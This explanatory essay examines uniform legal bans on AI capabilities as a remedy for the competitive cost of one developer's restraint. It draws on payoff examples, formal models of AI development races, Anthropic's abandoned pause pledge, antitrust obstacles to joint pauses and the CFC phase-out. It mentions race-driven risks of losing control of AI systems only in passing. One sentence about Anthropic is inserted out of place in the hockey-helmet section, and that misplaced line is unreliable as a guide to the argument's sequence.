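# Uniform bans on AI capabilities as a remedy for the competitive cost of restraint

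## What restraint costs one developer and what a ban on all would change

A uniform ban on an AI capability is a legal rule that forbids every developer it covers to build or supply a system that can do a specified thing, such as make sexual images of real people or break into computer networks. Supporters propose such bans partly because AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so one that leaves out a dangerous capability may lose business to rivals that keep it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. A ban that binds all of them sets a minimum level of restraint, so no developer can go below it to win customers.

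A rule of this sort is a capability prohibition. It applies to what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way, while a use prohibition forbids only a particular act. For example, a law against supplying image generators that can undress people in photographs is a capability prohibition. If the law banned only making such pictures, the generator could stay on sale. The difference affects competition between developers because a use prohibition removes the reward for supplying the capability only if it deters customers. If customers are seldom caught and keep buying, a developer that still supplies the capability keeps their business. A capability prohibition acts on the supplier directly, but it also stops harmless and protective uses of the same ability, such as a security team's attempts to break into its own network.

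### Helmets and rivals

The reasoning behind a common floor is older than the AI industry, and its best-known illustration comes from ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a Newsweek report on Teddy Green, a Boston player who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Players still didn't wear helmets. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would make them less effective and give opponents an advantage. One player told the magazine that it was foolish to go without a helmet, but that he did so because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. A later column in the Taipei Times (2005) makes the stronger claim that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

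After the injury, another of Green's fellow players announced that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew he did not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, likewise abandoned its pledge to pause. Schelling also noticed that a requirement can change how others see a choice. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing one, because the league requires it.

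Hockey is a simple case because a player's edge is purely relative, so nobody falls behind if every player sees slightly less well. A developer that gives up an AI capability can lose money in two ways, and a uniform ban prevents only one of them. The first is the competitive penalty, which is the revenue it loses when customers who wanted an AI system anyway choose a rival's because it refuses less. The second is the absolute loss, which is the revenue from customers who would pay only for that capability. If every rival gives up the capability too, the first group of customers has no reason to leave, but every developer loses the revenue from the second.

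### A worked example

In an invented example, developers A and B each earn 50 if neither offers a certain risky capability. If only one offers it, that developer takes 10 from its rival but loses 4 to legal liability and reputational damage, so it earns 56 and the rival earns 40. If both offer it, neither takes anything from the other and both lose 4, so each earns 46.

| | B leaves it out | B offers it |
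|---|---|---|
| **A leaves it out** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 56 |
| **A offers it** | A 56, B 40 | A 46, B 46 |

If B leaves the capability out, A earns 56 by offering it and 50 by abstaining. If B offers it, A earns 46 by offering it too and 40 by abstaining. A earns 6 more by offering it whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both offer it and earn 46, although both would have preferred the 50 they would earn if both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The competitive penalty is the 10 that a lone abstainer loses to its rival.

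If a law forbids the capability, a developer considering breaking it must weigh the gain against the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. If the expected penalty is above 6, it outweighs the gain from offering the capability in both columns of the table, so both developers comply and earn 50. The fine must be much larger if detection is poor. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, it must exceed 60, which is more than either developer earns in the whole period.

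The example so far contains no absolute loss, since the capability only moves customers between developers. Suppose the capability also brings each developer that offers it 7 from new customers. Each developer now earns 53 when both offer it, against 50 under a ban. A ban still removes the competitive penalty, but it leaves each developer 3 worse off, and the expected penalty needed to make them comply rises from 6 to 13. Developers who would welcome a ban on one capability may therefore oppose a ban on another.

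Leakage, the movement of a banned activity or its customers to providers the ban does not reach, also changes the result. Suppose there are no new customers, but a provider abroad takes an amount L from each developer when both comply, because it alone still supplies the banned capability. Each developer then earns 50 − L. A developer that breaks the ban wins back its own lost customers, takes the usual 10 from its rival and earns 56 before any punishment, so the expected penalty must now exceed 6 + L to deter it. If L is greater than 4, both developers earn less by complying than the 46 they earned with no ban. At L = 5, they earn 45 each, and the expected penalty must exceed 11. The public may gain little in return, since some of the activity continues abroad.

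Schelling found the same difficulty in whaling. If enough vessels hunt without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile for the whalers who practice it, however many there are. If the number of vessels outside a quota is fixed, each of them catches more as the vessels under the quota catch less.

The case for a ban also depends on who is harmed. In the table, the developers themselves pay 4 for the harm, which is the only reason they prefer joint restraint. If the harm fell only on outsiders, a lone offerer would earn 60 and its rival 40. If both offered the capability, each would earn 50, the same as under a ban, so they would have no common interest in one. The expected penalty would have to exceed 10 rather than 6 to deter them, and any leakage would leave them worse off than before the ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives non-consensual intimate imagery as an example of harm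 to third parties that companies may have too little incentive to prevent. For such capabilities, the case for a ban has to rest on the harm to victims. Liability law is an alternative in principle, because if courts made each offerer pay more than 10 for the harm, neither developer would offer the capability, with or without a ban.

### What models of AI races find

Researchers have studied similar incentives in formal models since 2013. Most of these models describe a race to build a very powerful system first, and few include a market for a single product feature, so their numerical results do not apply to a ban on one capability. The models are more useful for showing under which assumptions developers maintain restraint.

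*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of disaster, but this matters to the team's choice only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety once μ reaches en. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a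 safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. The model has no regulator or fines. Its remedies are fewer teams, less enmity and, to the researchers' surprise, less knowledge of one another's capabilities.

Evolutionary models introduced sanctions. In these models, strategies that earn more spread through a population of developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) describes one round of such a race. Teams share a market benefit in proportion to their speed, and a careful team also pays for its precautions. A careless team that moves twice as fast as a careful one therefore takes two thirds of the benefit. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers have a fixed chance of being exposed in each round, and they lose that round's earnings if they are. This is another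 form of the expected penalty in the worked example.

The results are less favourable to blanket rules than the table of A and B suggests. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) sorts races into three regions. In one, careful development is best for the group and prevails unaided. In another, fast and risky innovation is best and also prevails. In the region between them, care is better for everyone but competition selects against it. Sanctions on all careless conduct help there, but they also suppress useful innovation where risk-taking is better. Sanctions that apply only to developers who have made a voluntary commitment avoid this over-regulation in the model. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives a similar warning about excessive punishment by peers. A uniform ban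 is an unconditional sanction, so these results suggest that a legislature can do damage by banning the wrong capability, even with perfect enforcement.

Later authors dispute whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that competition between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. The paper assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. It infers that a race would heighten the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the systems, and would undermine liberal democracy. If this is right, a ban has to assure each side that the other is holding back, more than it has to punish violations.

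*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the outcome depends on how large the loss from a catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe win. If the loss is less than about 1.6 times that value, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does better to do what its rival does, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Only above about 8.9 times does a state do better to pause while its rival races. The model covers a single move between two players who agree on the size of the loss, and the 15 percent is an estimate drawn from expert surveys. Two of the paper's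 seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar middle range for firms instead of states. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, and is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. In between, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety. They earn more by keeping pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. If a firm can hide new capability until it deploys it, restraint becomes harder, because the firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In part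 of the middle range, joint restraint then survives only if the delay before the rival can respond is short enough.

In this model, the firms restrain themselves without a regulator because the disaster would destroy them. If it posed no risk to their own profits, for example because it harmed only other people, both would race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between one developer's restraint and a rule for all. In its model, three laboratories race through the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each devotes half of its computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would cut that research to almost nothing and the risk to 6 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the same limit, its rivals reduce the share of computing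 power they devote to capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Unilateral restraint therefore achieves 27 percent of the common rule's risk reduction, or 28 to 30 percent under milder limits. A joint pledge would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. It would keep the whole benefit of arriving early and bear only a third of the danger it added.

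Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model the race goes on as before.

These figures are scenario calculations. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and at 25 percent the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The omissions matter more for the question of bans. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs, assumes full compliance with the common rule, and includes no foreign laboratory that could ignore it. The calculations therefore exclude the absolute loss, the cost of enforcement and leakage. The result is good evidence that restraint by one developer is weak when competition for leadership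 is strong, but much weaker evidence that an actual ban would do four times as well.

Models that do include enforcement tend to be built on the assumption that it works. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives the regulator a well-designed audit with sufficiently large fines, at a fixed administrative cost. The more cautious *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that private liability can deter unsafe deployment in advance, though no court could collect after an existential disaster. It also finds that verification slows the development race but brings instability near the end, when one side may try to break out.

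*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a laboratory game responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Such a game is very different from decision-making in a company. But if the pattern carries over, a ban that doesn't cover every provider is unstable in a way the simple arithmetic leaves out, because the developers losing ground to a provider outside the ban are also the ones most tempted to break it.

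### Who asks for the ban

An old objection to regulation is that established firms seek it to burden their rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle gave this objection its lasting name in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons and supplied the public argument for them. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because they closed the legal competition for a day. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture investor Ben Horowitz among those who warned in 2026 that government intervention in AI could chiefly protect incumbents and their profits.

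In the worked example, suppose A is an established developer that never built the capability and B is a newcomer that did. A earns 40 and B earns 56. A ban moves both to 50, so A gains 10 and B loses 6. A would have reason to lobby for the ban even if the capability were harmless. Schelling made the same point in a footnote, noting that people who want to organise discipline among themselves may be conspirators building a monopoly, in which case outsiders should hope they fail.

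The Baptists in Yandle's story may still have been right about drink. If a firm profits from a rule, that is a reason to distrust its testimony, but the capability may still be dangerous. Makers of CFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, came to support international controls while they stood to sell the substitutes, but the gases really were damaging the ozone layer. A rule can also benefit both the industry and the public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could ruin public trust in the whole industry, so compulsory insurance might raise both general welfare and the profits of the leading firms. This argument holds where the harm also affects developers, like the cost of 4 in the table, but not where it falls only on others. To judge firms' motives, it is more useful to check whether the rule they ask for takes anything from them. A ban on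 something the incumbents already sell is harder to explain as self-interest than a ban on what only newcomers offer, or a licence that only large companies can afford.

### Three tests for a ban

Governments and companies have tried versions of a common minimum restriction on chemicals, AI products and individual developers, and have proposed others for hacking tools and superintelligence. Three tests distinguish a ban that removes the competitive disadvantage of restraint from one that only appears to.

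Enforcement works only if the expected penalty exceeds what a developer gains by breaking the rule. The expected penalty depends on the fine, but at least as much on whether anyone can see the violation. Any customer can inspect a capability in a public product, but one that a company keeps for internal use may stay hidden for months. Fudenberg and Koh find restraint hardest to sustain in that situation.

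Leakage depends on how far the law reaches and how easily the activity moves. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for controlling AI systems at the point where people run them. A single government could use sixteen of them, but only within its borders, and a determined actor can run the system elsewhere. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that taxes on data centres will likewise push computation towards cheaper jurisdictions, though less if jurisdictions act together. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are even harder to contain. Once copies are in circulation, customers can use the capability without going through a provider that the law could punish.

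The last test is whether the law states precisely what it forbids. If the wording is too narrow, a developer can supply nearly the same capability under another description. If it is too broad, it also covers legitimate products, which increases both the absolute loss and developers' resistance. Legislators often use a measurable proxy for the danger, such as the computing power used in training. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that firms may satisfy a formal benchmark while changing little about the underlying risk. Loose wording also weakens enforcement, because a developer that can dispute whether the rule covers its system is less likely to be punished, so the fine must be larger to deter it.

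## Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge and the limits on company agreements

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed to stop developing more powerful AI models if its safety measures could not keep up. This was unilateral restraint, since no law required the pledge and no rival had to match it. It also covered less than a ban would, because Anthropic promised only to wait until it had adequate safeguards, not to give up any capability permanently.

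### What the company promised

The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and assigned each a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The 2023 text, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

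The pledge always had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle.

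Part of the policy did take effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it implemented these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, also acted alone when it removed cyberattack material from a model's training in 2026. Developers do sometimes restrain themselves when the competitive penalty is small, but a pause in development would have set Anthropic back far more competitively than a filter.

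### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

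Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or stronger ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
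| Helping expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers on the main threats | Make the same case for well-resourced teams, probably with security that could stop most state-backed theft of a model |
| Automating AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish the results | Make the same case for teams backed by leading states and for the company's own staff, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

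Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons, but not at the higher levels, where the safeguards cost more. It thinks the best way to close this gap is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules so that developers don't compete to be the least careful.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a public list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

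Besides competition, Anthropic cited the need for safeguards that no company could build alone and a political climate hostile to regulation. RAND, a research organisation, had judged its own highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A rule binding every developer would not alone make that standard achievable, though it might lead to funding for the attempt.

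Anthropic had also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A legislature that banned models above such a threshold would face the same problem, and developers would also contest the answer in court. Williams and Freund also fault the old policy for giving Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

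### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the new policy contains what remains of the commitment to delay. It covers three situations, and Anthropic promises to delay in only two of them. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it does. In the remaining case, where a competitor has adopted a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower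 cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

These terms do not cover the case that matters most for a uniform ban, in which several developers are level and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and the evidence does not show that all its competitors are careful, so a single holdout is enough for neither promise to delay to apply. Its promises therefore apply only when restraint would do little harm to its competitive position or when everyone else already shows restraint.

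Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pledge. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it added that it might pause in situations that Appendix A does not cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it described the changes as mostly clarifications. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more control over outside review. Version 3.4, of 8 July, keeps the three situations, but a model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Steady progress does not meet the second condition, even if it would slow without AI tools. Anthropic rewrote this research threshold twice in five months and its threshold for new biological weapons once, and it concedes that the research threshold has been difficult to put into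 practice.

### Did competition force the change?

According to Anthropic, the pledge failed because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund largely accept this. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open change of policy to a pledge the company would not follow. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas admitting high risk in a report will attract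 less attention. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments.

Mowshowitz regards the change as a broken promise, though he credits Anthropic with announcing it early. He cites what employees told outsiders. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had rebuked a critic for doubting the pledge and called the conditions for a pause "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the lines were and never said they wouldn't move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that the 2023 text and many staff statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Mowshowitz also objects that the old exception let Anthropic follow a careless rival over a threshold,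 while the new policy lets it go first. Appendix A prevents that only if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic changed its policy before any pause fell due, so nobody knows whether it could have kept its promise or how far a pause would have set it back. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not arisen, and Mowshowitz thought it was arguably ahead of its rivals by then. It therefore acted on a forecast of competitive harm, which makes the case weaker evidence for the theory than a pledge abandoned after customers had left. The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic gained trust and recruits from a promise it was never likely to keep. They did not argue that it should pause merely because it had said it would, and Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company should never have published it.

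On either view, the pledge lacked an adequate penalty. Anthropic risked only its reputation by dropping it, and decided that the risk was worth taking. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. Only the disclosure parts of these frameworks have become law, so there is a common minimum standard for publishing a safety plan but none for pausing. California and New York now require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the EU has similar requirements.

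### Why rivals cannot simply agree to hold back

A company that would fall behind by pausing alone could agree with its competitors to pause together, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. A joint decision to delay models or limit their capabilities looks like a restriction of output.

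Felstead applies these rules to four versions of a scheme, proposed in 2023 by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- A developer that pauses by its own choice runs little risk, because the offence requires an agreement.
- Developers that sign a contract with one another to pause run a considerable risk of per se illegality.
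- If each developer instead signs with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails, a court may still see a coordinated restriction. Independent, objective tests would help them argue for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI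 and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the plaintiffs object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The employees offered this as a reason for government action, but the plaintiffs use it as evidence of coordination. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between rivals as a violation, so public statements of support on the same day may not be enough. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and it may discourage companies from answering one another's proposals in public. This could affect policies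 like Appendix A, since matching conditional promises from several developers might also look like an agreement.

Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' discussions but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

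The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Felstead thinks that joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests. An agreement to withhold products, which is the kind that would remove the competitive penalty for restraint, is much riskier legally.

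### Proposals for an exemption

Felstead offers four ways to reduce the legal risk, two through Congress and two through the antitrust agencies. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which subjects joint research to the rule of reason and lets participants limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so he would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

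The agencies could issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with explicit protection for safety research. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and had begun work on replacements by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement in advance, but the department may decline to state its intentions and can still sue after giving a favourable reply.

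Only the amended research act would clearly cover an agreement to pause. Guidelines and review letters do not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the plaintiffs who sued in September were private. Sharing information would let companies warn one another of a danger but not promise a joint response.

Few outside the industry have welcomed a broader exemption, though some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to shut out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to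 the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The experts considered whether existing law already allows such cooperation or whether the agencies need to give clearer guidance.

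The critics' suspicions are reasonable. An exemption would let the largest developers decide among themselves what to withhold and for how long, and outsiders could not easily tell a safety measure from a cartel. The exemption would also permit restraint without requiring it, so a developer could refuse to join and keep selling the capability. Members would gain by cheating unless their agreement included penalties.

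### A duty set by law

A statutory ban avoids most of this. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company that withdraws a capability because the law forbids it has not made one with its rivals. The legislature decides in public what to forbid, and the ban also binds developers that would never have signed an agreement. Companies may ask for such a law together, because US courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. Even the subscribers who sued say they do not object to the companies seeking regulation.

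Even under a ban, companies could still face a claim that they had restricted output if they privately agreed to withhold more than the law required, or agreed on how to interpret a vague prohibition. An official's informal request would offer less protection than a statute, because a company could refuse it. A precise ban therefore reduces the antitrust risk as well as making enforcement easier.

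The larger obstacle is political. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes its own account of the collective action problem, it should campaign harder for binding rules. When Anthropic's chief executive and his rivals urged a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

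## The phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol

A national law binds every company in the country but not their foreign rivals. American makers and users of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were under such a law for about a decade. CFCs are cheap, stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used as propellants in spray cans, coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, solvents for electronics and blowing agents for foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

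### The American aerosol ban

Consumers turned away from spray cans before the US government acted. From October 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants for nonessential uses, and the Food and Drug Administration did the same for food, medicines and cosmetics made after 15 December. Nangle (1989) reports in *Stratospheric Ozone* that Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden also banned CFC propellants, but that the European Economic Community cut their use by only 30 percent from 1976 levels and promised not to add production capacity.

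The American rule prohibited one use of CFCs, so a company could still make them and sell them for any other purpose. World output of the two main CFCs peaked in 1974 at over 700,000 tonnes and fell as aerosol use declined. By 1986 it was nearly back at the peak because demand for other uses had grown. The activity had shifted more to other uses than to other countries.

The ban seems to have done American companies little competitive harm. Most spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports an estimate that the switch saved American consumers $165 million a year. Foreign competition became a serious worry only when regulators turned to refrigerants, foams and solvents, where CFCs had no cheap replacement.

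### Why American industry accepted a treaty

EPA proposed a freeze on those other uses in 1980 but never completed the rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1984, and in the settlement EPA agreed that by May 1987 it would either propose regulations or justify not doing so. Early that year two Senate bills called for a 95 percent phase-out. American companies could therefore expect strict limits at home whatever other countries did. They had a lot to lose, because they used a third of the world's CFCs and $128 billion of installed equipment depended on the chemicals.

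In 1986 the industry's lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, was still predicting that no fully satisfactory alternative would appear in the foreseeable future. That September it nevertheless said it would accept a worldwide limit on the growth of production capacity. DuPont, the largest American producer, also supported international controls, and announced in October that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years if the incentives were right. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains the change largely by foreign competition. American companies did not want costly restrictions that their rivals escaped, and they preferred uniform international rules to the stricter domestic ones that seemed inevitable. Companies developing substitutes, including DuPont, also stood to gain customers abroad.

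CFC producers had not asked for a phase-out. When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman said the treaty did not need to impose cutbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. She said substitutes were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

The US government shared the industry's concern about rivals. Late in the negotiations, it demanded that the treaty take effect only if states with 90 percent of world production ratified it, which in practice would have given every producing country a veto. The official reason, according to a Los Angeles Times editorial (1987), was to protect against unfair competition from producers that might stay out. The editorial called the demand bad trade policy. The final text required ratification by only eleven states that together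 accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption.

This history supports the theory that a common minimum standard can win over companies that fear a competitive penalty, but only if they expect to be regulated anyway. The industry wanted equal rules once the lawsuit and the Senate bills led it to expect regulation. Without them, its cheapest option would have been no rules for anyone.

### What the treaty limits

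Twenty-four nations that together produced two-thirds of all CFCs signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) on 16 September. It initially covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. It covers these chemicals whether they are pure or in a mixture, but not when they are in finished products such as refrigerators.

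The Montreal Protocol limits a country's total tonnage for each group of chemicals, with each chemical weighted by its power to destroy ozone. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so ten tonnes of CFC-113 count as eight. Because the limit applies to the group's total rather than to each chemical, a country could start with the chemicals that were easiest to give up.

The treaty limits both production and consumption. Negotiators had argued over which to control, and chose both so that no region would gain a commercial advantage. They defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. A country can't comply by closing its factories and buying the same gas abroad, because imports count as consumption. Production excludes anything the country destroys by an approved method or converts entirely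 into other chemicals. It also excludes recycled gas, an exemption that smugglers later used.

The first schedule was modest. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and halve it by 1998. The parties to the treaty then tightened the limits at a series of meetings and added new chemicals to the controlled list.

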